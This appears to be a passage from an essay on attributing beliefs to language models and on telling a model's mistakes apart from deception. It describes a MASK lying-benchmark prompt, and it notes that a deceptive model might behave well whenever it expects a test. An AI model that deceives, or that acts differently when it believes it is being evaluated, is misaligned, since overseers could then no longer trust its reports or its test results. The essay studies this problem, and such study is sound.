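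Even then, the model may treat the exercise as fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for lying, that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the President about a possible breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were safe, but it also described its posture and expression, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers showed Gemini prompts like this and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

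Developers can reduce the harm without knowing what the model believes. A confident definition of a fake disease misleads the reader regardless, and developers can count such definitions and train the model not to give them. But they do need to know what the model believes to tell whether it is mistaken or deceptive, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it expects a test.

### Is stability on familiar things enough?

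One reply is that models are consistent about most things people rely on them for. A model that says Canberra is the capital of Australia will normally also plan a trip to Parliament House there and correct someone who says the capital is Sydney. We can predict this behaviour by attributing the belief to the model, and its contradictions about pericline circuits don't make the prediction less accurate. Despite its doubts, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that questioning a model is often enough to find out what it believes, provided that its answers agree across rewordings and the model isn't keeping up a lie.

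I think this reply is right about ordinary facts.

An attributed belief is less helpful for questions about existence, because people rarely need to ask a chatbot whether a well-known place like Canberra exists. They ask about the syndrome in an unfamiliar preprint or the case in a legal brief, and models answer least consistently about such names. A user can ask about the name in several wordings and in fresh sessions, and treat any disagreement as a reason to look for a source, although agreement is only weak evidence that the thing exists.
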